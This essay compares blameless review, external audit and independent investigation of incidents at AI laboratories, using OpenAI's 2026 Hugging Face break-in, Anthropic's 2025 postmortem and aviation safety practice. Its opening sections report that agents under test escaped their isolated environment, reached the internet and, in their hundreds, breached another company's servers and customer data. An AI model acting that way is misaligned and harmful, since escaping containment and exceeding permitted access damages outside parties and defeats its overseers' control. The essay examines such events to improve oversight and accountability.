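# Reviewing incidents at AI laboratories: blameless review, external audit and independent investigation

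## What an incident review is, and who answers to whom

An incident review is an inquiry, after something has gone wrong, into what happened, why it happened and what should change. Airlines, hospitals and software companies have long held them. AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, also hold them, and in 2026 some of the incidents they had to review affected people outside the company. In July of that year, agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

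### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, each carrying out its task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. They reached the public internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for a way to pass the test. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), outside researchers counted roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one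 another, more than 70,000 messages and files between them, and about 700 agents in the attack. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and informed law enforcement. On 19 July, an alert about other activity by the agents led OpenAI to investigate, and its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face has since confirmed that the agents reached five customer datasets, according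 to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's report on the legal case that followed.

### Incidents, near misses and the people outside

An *incident* is any event in which an AI system, or its developer's operations, caused or nearly caused harm that nobody intended. This excludes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write malware. A near miss is an incident that caused no harm.

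Whether an event was a near miss can depend on whose harm one counts. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June to unusual activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to agents taking the same test that later led to the break-in, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. These events were an incident with modest damage for OpenAI's engineers and a near miss for Hugging Face, which had no way of knowing about them. A laboratory that grades events by the damage to itself will rate some of them lower than outsiders would.

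Reporting laws can cover even fewer incidents. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, Zaheed Kara notes that California officials did not consider even the Hugging Face break-in serious enough to trigger the state's mandatory reporting rule. He proposes extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

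An external stakeholder is a person or body outside the laboratory with something at stake in an incident. Hugging Face is the obvious one here. Its customers are also stakeholders, as are the holders of four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI disclosed in an update of 28 July that the agents had used those accounts too. Users of OpenAI's products, its investors and governments have a less direct stake. These parties want different things from a review. Hugging Face needs to know exactly what the agents touched so that it can repair its systems and warn its customers. A state government may care more about whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the same thing could soon happen to a hospital.

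### What accountability requires

In his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is more useful for comparing kinds of review than the looser sense in which people often use "accountable", to mean only "responsible" or "open".

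By Bovens's definition, OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is by itself only disclosure, even though it is a substantial explanation. It runs to more than 30 pages and includes a timeline to the minute, and in it OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But OpenAI chose what to explain, and readers with further questions have no right to an answer. They can form a judgement, and customers who dislike what they read can leave, which puts some pressure on the company. The report becomes part of an accountable relationship only if a body can press the company on its contents.

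### Three relations that are easy to confuse

Asking whether a review is "accountable" or "independent" conflates three questions: whether the investigator answers to the laboratory, whether the laboratory answers to the investigator, and whether either answers to the people harmed.

**The investigator and the laboratory.** The teams that ran OpenAI's internal response reported regularly to its executive leadership. Its lawyers brought in outside experts, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, reviewed the investigation and the repairs. It makes recommendations to the leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. All of this reporting stays within OpenAI and its parent foundation. This helps get repairs done because the people who receive the findings can act on them at once. On 25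 July, for example, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. But the arrangement causes difficulty when the leadership's own choices may be contributing factors, meaning conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. The decision to resume testing on 7 July may be one. An employee who has to report on that decision to the people who made or approved it is in an awkward position, however honest everyone is.

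The researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, were more independent, though OpenAI had invited them and could redact their report. By November, METR was also one of four outside evaluators with a new agreement for access to OpenAI's models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

**The laboratory and the investigator.** A laboratory can refuse an outside researcher's request for a log file. State governments can make requests too, but they also have legal means to compel a response, and they have used both with OpenAI. A coalition of 15 state attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve evidence, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them safely. Alabama,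 a member of the coalition, also issued a subpoena, a legal demand for answers, which it announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Of all the inquiries into the incident, the lawsuit comes closest to Bovens's full relation, because a court can require an explanation, judge it and attach consequences.

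Some evidence suggests that investigators with legal powers learn things the public does not. According to California's complaint, as Sài Gòn Giải Phóng relays it from NBC News, OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents under test, and had made only 27 of them public. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the 80 may include many trivial events.

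A company under legal investigation has good reason to answer through its lawyers, which is a drawback if the main aim is to learn why something happened. Alabama's announcement accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" before the company had answered any questions under the subpoena. In a statement carried in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson said the California suit singled the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He also pointed to the company's "extensive and transparent effort" since July. Neither the accusation nor the reply explains why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

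OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July what it had found, worked with it on the forensic investigation and contributed to its post-mortem, the written review Hugging Face was preparing of its own side of the event. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for the collaboration in a statement that OpenAI printed with its first announcement. By the public record, OpenAI's cooperation was apparently generous, but OpenAI could have ended it at any point. Hugging Face had no standing right to question OpenAI's engineers or to comment on the findings before publication. Hugging Face promised to contact any affected parties directly, so it answers to its customers, but OpenAI, whose agents opened those customers' data, does not answer to them in the same way.

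The state lawsuits do not close this gap. An attorney general acts for the public of one state and takes no instructions from the company that suffered the break-in. Neither remedy that the Associated Press describes in the California case would compensate Hugging Face.

The three relations are separate, so a reform can fix one without changing the others. Public funding would free outside investigators from depending on the laboratory for money, but it would not give them access to its logs. A subpoena gives investigators access to the files, but the breached company may still learn the results only from the press.

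### Three kinds of review

An organisation conducts a blameless review internally after an outage, a breach or another failure above a threshold it has set for itself. Colleagues reconstruct what happened, assuming that the people involved acted in good faith on what they knew. They then write an account of the contributing factors, with a list of repairs for named teams to carry out.

In an external audit, an outside party compares what an organisation does with stated criteria, such as a technical standard or the organisation's own published safety policy, and gives an opinion on whether the organisation meets them. An audit is usually required by a contract or law, or scheduled in advance, and can take place without an accident.

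A no-blame investigation begins when an accident is of a type that the law designates for investigation, as most air crashes are. The investigating body, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, is independent of everyone it examines. It looks for causes, with the stated purpose of preventing similar accidents, and leaves fault and liability to the courts. It publishes its findings and safety recommendations in a report.

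Colleagues in a blameless review would ask what made the advice of 27 June to let the test run on look reasonable at the time: what the alert showed, what the staff on call knew about earlier episodes, and whom they could have consulted. An auditor would ask whether the company had a written rule for such alerts and whether the staff followed it. Investigators from an independent body would ask everything the colleagues asked, but they could also ask who had decided how the company staffed and ran its monitoring, and they would publish the answer even if the company objected.

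### What depends on being colleagues

Blameless review and no-blame investigation have similar names and share an aim, but some features of blameless review depend on the reviewer and the reviewed belonging to the same organisation. Using it from outside an organisation requires knowing which features these are and what replaces them.

Blameless review depends on the reviewers and the people under review sharing the same management, most clearly in its promise not to punish. An employer can make that promise because it controls the discipline. An outside investigator cannot waive the employer's discipline, let alone a prosecutor's charges, and once a state has sued, a frank internal memo may become an exhibit. A colleague can usually read the logs and talk to the person who wrote the code, while an outsider needs an invitation or a legal power to do so. Repairs also depend on a shared management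 that can assign the work and later check that it was done.

An internal review also depends partly on self-interest. A company bears much of the loss when its own service fails, so it has good reason to find the cause. In July 2026, much of the loss fell on Hugging Face.

The assumption of good faith protects individuals, so that an engineer can admit a mistake without fearing for her job. It is far from clear that outsiders should extend the same protection to a company. OpenAI writes about its own lapses much as a blameless review would. It mentions "on-call response staff" without names and promises to look at "process and operating practices". Bonta does not blame individual engineers for the break-in either. In his press statement he calls it the "predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. Both accounts focus on the organisation rather than individuals,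 but only Bonta's finds the organisation at fault. Inside a company, saying "the system failed" spares individuals, but the same words can be an accusation when they come from an outsider, who sees the company itself as the system.

Some of the proposals in the GovAI brief could supply the missing parts. In place of the employer's promise, Kara suggests trials of legal safe harbours, which would shield companies that report early and candidly. Rules on which data developers must preserve, together with mandatory independent investigation of serious cases, would give investigators some of the access a colleague has. To get repairs made, he wants developers to plan fixes for their failures and someone to make sure the fixes happen.

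## Blameless review inside one organisation

### Origins in safety research and software

Software companies took the idea of blameless review from industries where mistakes can kill people. The psychologist James Reason supplied much of the theory. He argued that pilots, air traffic controllers and other front-line staff rarely start an accident. He thought they usually inherit a bad situation that has been developing for a long time, and that the way to reduce their errors is to change the conditions they work in.

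Reason wrote the foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network, a joint industry and government group. In it he welcomed the "no-blame" cultures of the 1990s as an improvement on punitive ones, but he thought they had two serious weaknesses. They ignored people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things, and they offered no good way to tell a culpable act from an honest one. He preferred a *just culture*, a policy that protects honest error from punishment but keeps sanctions for reckless or deliberate wrongdoing.

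Sidney Dekker, who writes on human factors and safety, criticises what he calls the "Bad Apple Theory", the belief that an organisation can get rid of error by getting rid of the people who err. John Allspaw took up this criticism in a 2012 post about engineering at Etsy, an online marketplace. In *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, the copy on his blog Kitchen Soap, he asks reviewers to look for the "second story" behind an error. If the first story is that an engineer ran the wrong command, the second explains why the command looked right to her at the time and what in the company's tools or routines made it dangerous.

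The 2012 post described an outlook but gave no practical instructions, as Allspaw acknowledged when Etsy (2016) published a guide for people who lead these reviews. Google's engineers described much of the procedure in two books on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. The first book covers these reviews, or postmortems, in its chapter *Postmortem Culture*.

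### From trigger to circulation

Google's second *Postmortem Culture* chapter, in the later book, describes the review of a real outage. Staff were retiring a rack of servers with an automated job that wiped the disks and then removed the machines from service. The wiping worked but a later step failed, so they ran the job again to find the fault. By then the list of machines to wipe was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter" instead of doing nothing. Within minutes it had wiped every machine of that type worldwide. Google's main data centres took over the traffic, and few users noticed the slight delay during the two days of reinstallation.

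Google advises teams to decide in advance which events will require a review. Common triggers are downtime above a threshold, any data loss, intervention by an engineer, slow recovery, and a monitoring failure that left people to discover the problem themselves. Any stakeholder can also ask for a review. Etsy uses a looser test. According to its *Blameless problem solving*, it reviews significant events whose outcome surprised its staff. An event can surprise people without causing downtime, so this test could pick up near misses that a threshold would not.

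The participants then build a timeline together. Allspaw wants each engineer to describe what she did and when, what effects she saw, what she expected and assumed, and how she understood the sequence of events at the time. Computer logs can supply the actions and their times but not her expectations or assumptions, so the review needs her cooperation.

The reviewers use the timeline to work out the contributing factors. Teams at Google choose among several causal methods, but the review is always supposed to focus on what went wrong rather than who did it. The factors in the outage above included the mishandled empty list and the lack of adequate limits on how fast the automation could act. Google's engineers also wrote a deliberately bad review of the same outage as an example of what to avoid. It holds one engineer solely responsible and proposes to make humans "less error-prone".

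The reviewers turn the factors into action items. Google wants each item to have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state. If an item only says to "improve" something, nobody can tell when the work is finished. One item from the real review was to add an alert for whenever more than a set percentage of machines had disappeared. Another was to stop any single operation from affecting servers across certain boundaries.

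Next, a group of senior engineers reviews the draft to check whether the team kept the key data, measured the full impact, examined the causes in enough depth and gave the repairs a suitable priority. The document then goes to a wider group of engineers and into a repository of past incidents. Google recommends sharing the document with the whole company by default and, where possible, with customers. New staff use these documents to re-enact past incidents. In the case of the wiped servers, the team wrote and circulated its review less than a week after closing the incident.

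### The argument for leaving out blame

The case for this procedure has four premises:

1. The people closest to an event know most about it.
2. They hide what could get them punished.
3. Most causes lie in the system and not in individuals.
4. The organisation that learns the causes can also make the repair.

If all four are true, an organisation gains more from a candid account than from punishing whoever gave it. Allspaw describes a cycle in which managers punish an engineer for a failure, other engineers stop trusting them and withhold details, and managers lose track of how people really do the work. Faults then stay hidden until they cause the next failure.

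### What the people closest to an event know

Only the staff who reran the wiping job could say why a second attempt had looked safe. Investigators at Naviair, which provides air traffic control in Denmark, also depend on what the people involved can tell them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that they first gather the radar and voice recordings and then interview the controllers face to face. Most of the investigators have to keep working as controllers, which gives them credibility with the people they interview.

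However, people close to an event see only part of it. Naviair soon found that many dangerous situations arose between controllers and pilots, for example when they understood a procedure differently. Controllers could describe only their side of such a misunderstanding, so Naviair invited the safety officers of the major Danish airlines to meetings twice a year. Google deals with a similar problem by having everyone involved in an incident help write the review and letting other teams question it.

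These remedies help most when the people with the missing knowledge are colleagues, or outsiders willing to share it. They help less with causes further up the organisation. An engineer on night duty can explain why she ignored an alert, but she may not know why her company put only one person on that shift. The premise is therefore strong for explaining why a decision made sense at the time, but weaker for identifying who created the conditions for it.

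### Whether people hide what could get them punished

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson (1996) tested whether better-run hospital units made fewer drug errors. She compared the rates of detected errors in eight units with staff ratings of their nurse manager and their unit. The highly rated units had higher rates of detected errors, the opposite of what she had expected. She reasoned that the detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. She suggested that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

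The way the units were managed fits this reading. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units, who recalls that after a mistake she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". In the more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. Units within the same hospital differed in this way, so a hospital-wide policy cannot explain the pattern.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody assigned managers to them at random. Edmondson's explanation is plausible, but the count leaves out undetected errors, so staff in the open units may really have made more. The comparison also gives no evidence that patients in those units came to less harm.

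Denmark provides a larger test because it changed the reporting rules for its whole aviation industry. According to a presentation for the Danish civil aviation authority by Christensen (2007), freedom of information law forced the authority to disclose the contents of safety reports in 1997, and by 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996. Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. It requires pilots, controllers and other licence holders to report safety events within 72 hours, keeps their names confidential, and bars anyone from prosecuting or disciplining them on the basis of what they report. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

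In the first year, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network. This 65-fold rise overstates the change in candour. Only 40 to 50 of the 980 reports concerned losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules permit. The guide gives the same earlier figure of 15 for this category, which suggests that controllers had previously reported little else. Reports of losses of separation, the only type of event that allows a fair comparison, therefore roughly tripled.

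*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's own account to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), records a smaller increase in reports on flight operations, just over 75%. Pilots had already been filing these reports under the old rules. All these numbers are hard to interpret, mainly because Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment at the same time. Naviair also set up a new investigation department in the same period and began giving feedback to everyone who reported. The totals don't show how much of the rise came from removing the threat of punishment.

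Cases in which protection failed give some further support. Moxon, in FlightGlobal, describes a near miss at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, when a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. The authorities prosecuted three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Incident reports from controllers then fell by half. Dekker and Laursen find that elsewhere, too, reports fall sharply or stop when legal proceedings threaten to expose the people who filed them, and rise a great deal when a system becomes confidential.

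This is good evidence that fear reduces reporting, but much weaker evidence that blameless review makes anything safer. More reports do not mean fewer accidents, and the Danish paper gives no accident figures, although it says that reports of possible runway incursions led the authority and the service providers to take action. The Belgian air traffic company skeyes received 2,029 reports in 2025, 20 times as many as 15 years earlier. Its *Safety culture* treats the growth as a clear sign of a better safety culture. This may be right, but wider reporting rules could produce the same growth. The studies also measure whether people come forward, whereas a software review usually starts when everyone already knows about the outage. The review then depends on how much the participants are willing to explain.

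*Blameful Post-Mortems*, a post on the management blog Stay SaaSy, argues that engineers have little to fear, since one who causes a five-minute outage will not go to jail, and that companies should simply expect honesty and dismiss people who conceal things. But fear of a scolding was enough to discourage the nurses in Edmondson's study from reporting errors, and managers can only dismiss people for concealment that they discover. Denmark combines the two approaches. A controller who reports an error gets immunity, and one who fails to report it can be fined.

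### Whether most causes lie in the system

Reason estimated that when aviation organisations judge the actions that contribute to bad events, they find only around 10% culpable. He offered this as a general indication from organisations that had tried to separate culpable actions from blameless ones, and he did not cite a study. The figure concerns blame, which is different from cause. A controller's honest slip may be the main cause of a near collision, and a reckless act may do damage only because a safeguard was missing.

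Blameless reviews are also problematic as evidence for this premise. Google's reviewers start by assuming that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. People who start there and look for faults in the system will find some, because every complex system has them.

The premise can survive in a more modest form, that repairing the system prevents more failures than reprimanding people does. An organisation can accept this without knowing what share of causes lies in the system. Correcting the treatment of the empty list protects Google from mistakes by any engineer, careful or careless, whereas a warning to one engineer has no effect on the next. This version fails when the same person keeps taking reckless risks. It also helps little when the fault in the system is a decision by senior management, which the reviewers may have no power to change.

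### Responsibility and the culpability test

A more common complaint is that blameless review leaves no one responsible. Stay SaaSy argues that software companies copied a practice designed for rare disasters and applied it to small failures that happen every week. Official bodies change rules or laws after a plane crash, but the follow-up work after a software outage often goes to a team with other priorities. Without new rules to drive improvement, the post argues, companies depend on people knowing that a failure was theirs to prevent. It therefore insists that every incident is the fault of one person or team, even if it is sometimes fair for there to be no consequences.

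Allspaw replies that engineers who can speak safely become "very much on the hook" for helping the company avoid the same failure again. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment*, which reports on a session he led, calls this forward-looking accountability. The named owner of an action item is accountable in this sense. This largely answers the complaint, as long as someone checks that the owner does the work. It does not address the case of an engineer who knowingly broke a rule.

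Reason's culpability test is meant for that case. A panel applies it separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an event, in five steps:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage, which is likely to be a matter for the authorities outside the company.
2. Was the person under the influence of an unauthorised substance? A medical reason reduces the blame but does not remove it.
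3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, this may be a reckless violation. If not, the system induced the violation.
4. Would another motivated person with the same competence and qualifications have made the same error in the same circumstances? This is the *substitution test*. If the answer is yes, the person is probably blameless. If it is no, the panel looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before it considers negligence.
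5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The latest error may still be blameless, but extra training or counselling may be in order.

Stay SaaSy describes an engineer who releases software during an agreed freeze to look good in a performance assessment, and takes the service down for two days. Under Reason's third step, this would probably count as a reckless violation, so both approaches allow the company to punish him. The staff who reran the wiping job would probably pass the substitution test. The two approaches differ over ordinary mistakes, where Stay SaaSy wants the company to name someone at fault and Reason does not.

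The severity of the outcome is not part of the test. The guide's justification is that people can control their intentions but not when an error will happen or how much damage it will do. This is fair to employees, but it may look less fair to someone who has suffered the damage.

The test also leaves open who should apply it. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial* (2022), from the European air traffic organisation, puts "who draws the line" first among the three main questions for any just culture. Allspaw believes managers cannot draw the line without the engineers who do the work. The Global Aviation Information Network suggests that a team from safety, operations, management and human resources draw it, and wants the department that collects reports to be separate from anyone who can impose discipline.

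All of these people work inside the organisation, and the test examines individuals. The psychologist Patrick Hudson's extended version includes questions for managers, such as how they came to sign off poor procedures, but it does not cover whether the company as a whole took a reckless risk with other people's property. A panel could clear every member of OpenAI's on-call staff who advised on 27 June that nobody needed to stop the test, without considering whether OpenAI should have been running it with some of its safeguards switched off.

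### Whether the organisation that learns will make the repair

After the outage, Google's engineers spent several weeks checking their automation and adding safeguards. Three years later, a similar incident took servers out of use again, but Google reports that the earlier work dramatically reduced the number affected. Google also credits its postmortems with reducing outages in general. It publishes no figures for either claim and has no comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

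An organisation that can make a repair may still not make it. Google concedes that people often forget action items that nobody tracks, and that a company which rewards engineers for writing reviews but not for finishing the repairs will accumulate unfinished repairs. Google holds two "FixIt" weeks a year in which engineers compete to close the most items. When incidents repeat, it advises teams to ask whether new features are taking priority over reliability.

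That is a good question, but the people who set the priorities also decide what to do with the answer. Inside a company, the repair depends on managers putting it ahead of the engineers' other work.

### Anthropic's three bugs

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, eventually found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs them, and reviewed the failure in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

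The first bug misrouted some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of the model that could take in much longer texts. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A review that gave only the initial 0.8% figure would have greatly understated the problem for programmers.

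The second bug came from a faulty configuration on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips Claude runs on. Claude writes by calculating probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word, and choosing among the likely ones. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely token. Anthropic confirmed this in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. Anthropic does not say what share of requests either of these two bugs affected.

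The history of the compiler bug is a good example of a second story. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the cause, so they removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. An account that stopped at "engineers removed a safeguard" would be accurate, but it would not explain why a competent person did so or how to prevent it next time.

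Several things delayed detection. Anthropic's standard tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Privacy controls restricted engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, its staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

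Blameless review suited this incident. Anthropic's staff had the code, the records and the power to reverse their own changes, and the company had a commercial reason to restore the quality of its product. Even for the compiler fault, Anthropic did not have to wait for other engineers to correct it at its source, because it switched to a more exact but slightly less efficient calculation. Anthropic also published the postmortem promptly, five days after announcing on 12 September in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

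The document blames no engineer, though Anthropic does not call it blameless, and the only staff named are the writer and those he thanks. Anthropic promises more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on the live service and better tools for investigating complaints. The published list has no owners or deadlines. Google would expect both in an internal review, and Anthropic may keep them elsewhere. Users can see whether Claude's answers improve, but they cannot check the percentages or the company's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand.

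### The four parts of blamelessness

Blamelessness combines four arrangements that an organisation can adopt separately. Google's postmortems and Danish air traffic reporting both include all four, in different forms.

| Part | Google's postmortems | Danish air traffic reporting, as SKYbrary describes it |
|---|---|---|
| No punitive purpose | The review does not accuse any person or team | The law bars punishment on the basis of a report, with exceptions |
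| Presumed good faith | Reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew | Investigators make the same allowance for error, but can name a reporter to management for gross negligence or substance abuse |
| Peers as reviewers | Senior engineers assess the draft | Trained investigators, most of whom still work as controllers, examine the event |
| Reviewers whose organisation owns the repair | The company's own teams carry out the action items | Naviair can retrain controllers and change its procedures, but needs the airlines' help with pilots |

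A review that isn't meant to punish can still have consequences for the person who reports. Naviair may retrain a controller after a report, or even withdraw a certification. It regards these as safety measures, though a controller who loses a certification may see little difference from punishment. In Denmark the protection from punishment is also set in law, so it binds prosecutors as well as the employer.

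Presuming good faith is different from not punishing people, because an investigator with no power to punish anyone can still suspect that a witness is lying. The last two parts, review by peers and the authority to assign repairs, can also exist separately. An engineer from a rival laboratory could judge, as a peer, whether she would have made the same mistake, but she could not assign anyone to fix it. The chief executive could order the repair but might not understand the code.

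## No-blame investigation by an independent body

Air accident investigators cannot promise a pilot that she will keep her job. Their investigations can still be both independent and blameless because legal rules partly replace the trust that colleagues rely on inside a company.

### Annex 13 and its sole objective

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, contains the international standards for investigating aircraft accidents and incidents. Its main clause, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability from its purpose. Courts and regulators can still apportion both, but according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), they must do so in proceedings separate from the safety investigation.

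Annex 13 also requires investigators to be independent. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, credits the combination of independence and no-blame investigation with letting investigators review crucial evidence and reach conclusions about the cause. The two requirements plausibly support each other. A witness has less reason to hide things from an investigator who is not building a case against her. If the investigators worked for the airline, the public might suspect them of withholding blame to protect their colleagues.

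*What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an article in ICAO's magazine Uniting Aviation, explains that a country with a special interest in an accident, for example because many of its citizens were affected, may appoint an expert. The expert can visit the scene, see the factual information that the investigating country releases, and receive the final report. Hugging Face had no comparable right in OpenAI's investigation.

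### The NTSB's procedure

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) learned of the collision about 12 minutes later and sent a team the next day. Its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists the groups the investigators formed to cover air traffic control, helicopter operations, flight recorders, medical evidence and other subjects.

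The NTSB brings in outside organisations as *parties* to an investigation to supply technical staff and information. The parties in this case included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the airport's control tower; the Army; the airline that operated the jet; the helicopter's manufacturer; and the pilots' and controllers' unions. Most of them had something to lose from the findings.

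A presentation on the National Academies website describes how the NTSB limits the parties' influence. The parties help establish the facts and share information with one another, but the NTSB does the analysis without them. A party that disagrees can submit its own analysis to the public docket, the published file of evidence, as can any member of the public. The docket for the Washington collision runs to more than 19,000 pages.

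The NTSB can make recommendations before it finishes an investigation. On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, it urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were landing on the runway the jet had been approaching. It held a three-day public hearing that summer. *One year later, NTSB looks to determine cause of DC midair collision* (Skores, 2026) reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, asked an FAA official whether the controller should have told the jet's crew about the helicopter, and that he said yes.

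At the end of an investigation, the staff present a draft report to the board's members, who discuss it in public and decide by majority vote. Members can publish concurring or dissenting opinions. On 27 January 2026 the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, which the recipients do not have to follow. It also agreed on a statement of *probable cause*, its formal conclusion about what caused the accident. The statement can list several causes, followed by contributing factors.

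The statement on the Washington collision begins with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. It then lists the air traffic system's overreliance on *visual separation*, in which a pilot takes responsibility for seeing another aircraft and keeping clear of it. The other causes it lists include the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower team's loss of awareness under a high workload, and the Army's failure to make sure that its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

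The investigators had access to every organisation's evidence, so they could find things that no party could have found alone. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to a different runway. The helicopter's cockpit recorder showed that the crew never received this word. When he later told them to pass behind the jet, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. A review by either side would have had only half of the exchange. Naviair had to invite the Danish airlines to meetings to get around the same problem.

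### The argument over the party system

The party system gives a role in the investigation to the organisations with the most to lose from it. Salon (1999) reported that many people considered this the NTSB's "glaring weakness", since airlines and manufacturers could be defendants in lawsuits over the same crash. The best-known failure followed the explosion of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, in 1996. Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies proving or disproving that vapour in the centre fuel tank could have ignited. But it had withheld a study of that question in the military version of the aircraft.

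Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, commissioned a review from the research organisation RAND. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or appear to. They recommended strengthening the system rather than abolishing it. They also found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations.

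The main argument for keeping the parties is that investigators need the manufacturer's expertise. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), the NTSB had about 400 staff and an annual budget of $57 million when RAND studied it. An agency of that size cannot employ a specialist in every engine and cockpit display. The people who designed a part know how it should work, and without them investigators could easily miss a sign that it had malfunctioned.

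Some experts would prefer the NTSB to get this knowledge from government laboratories and universities, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). That would reduce the conflict of interest, and a university could repeat a manufacturer's tests, but it would be less useful for finding out which tests the manufacturer had already done. The Congressional Research Service also recorded concerns about industry lobbying over the scope and wording of findings. Leaving the parties out of the analysis would not prevent such lobbying.

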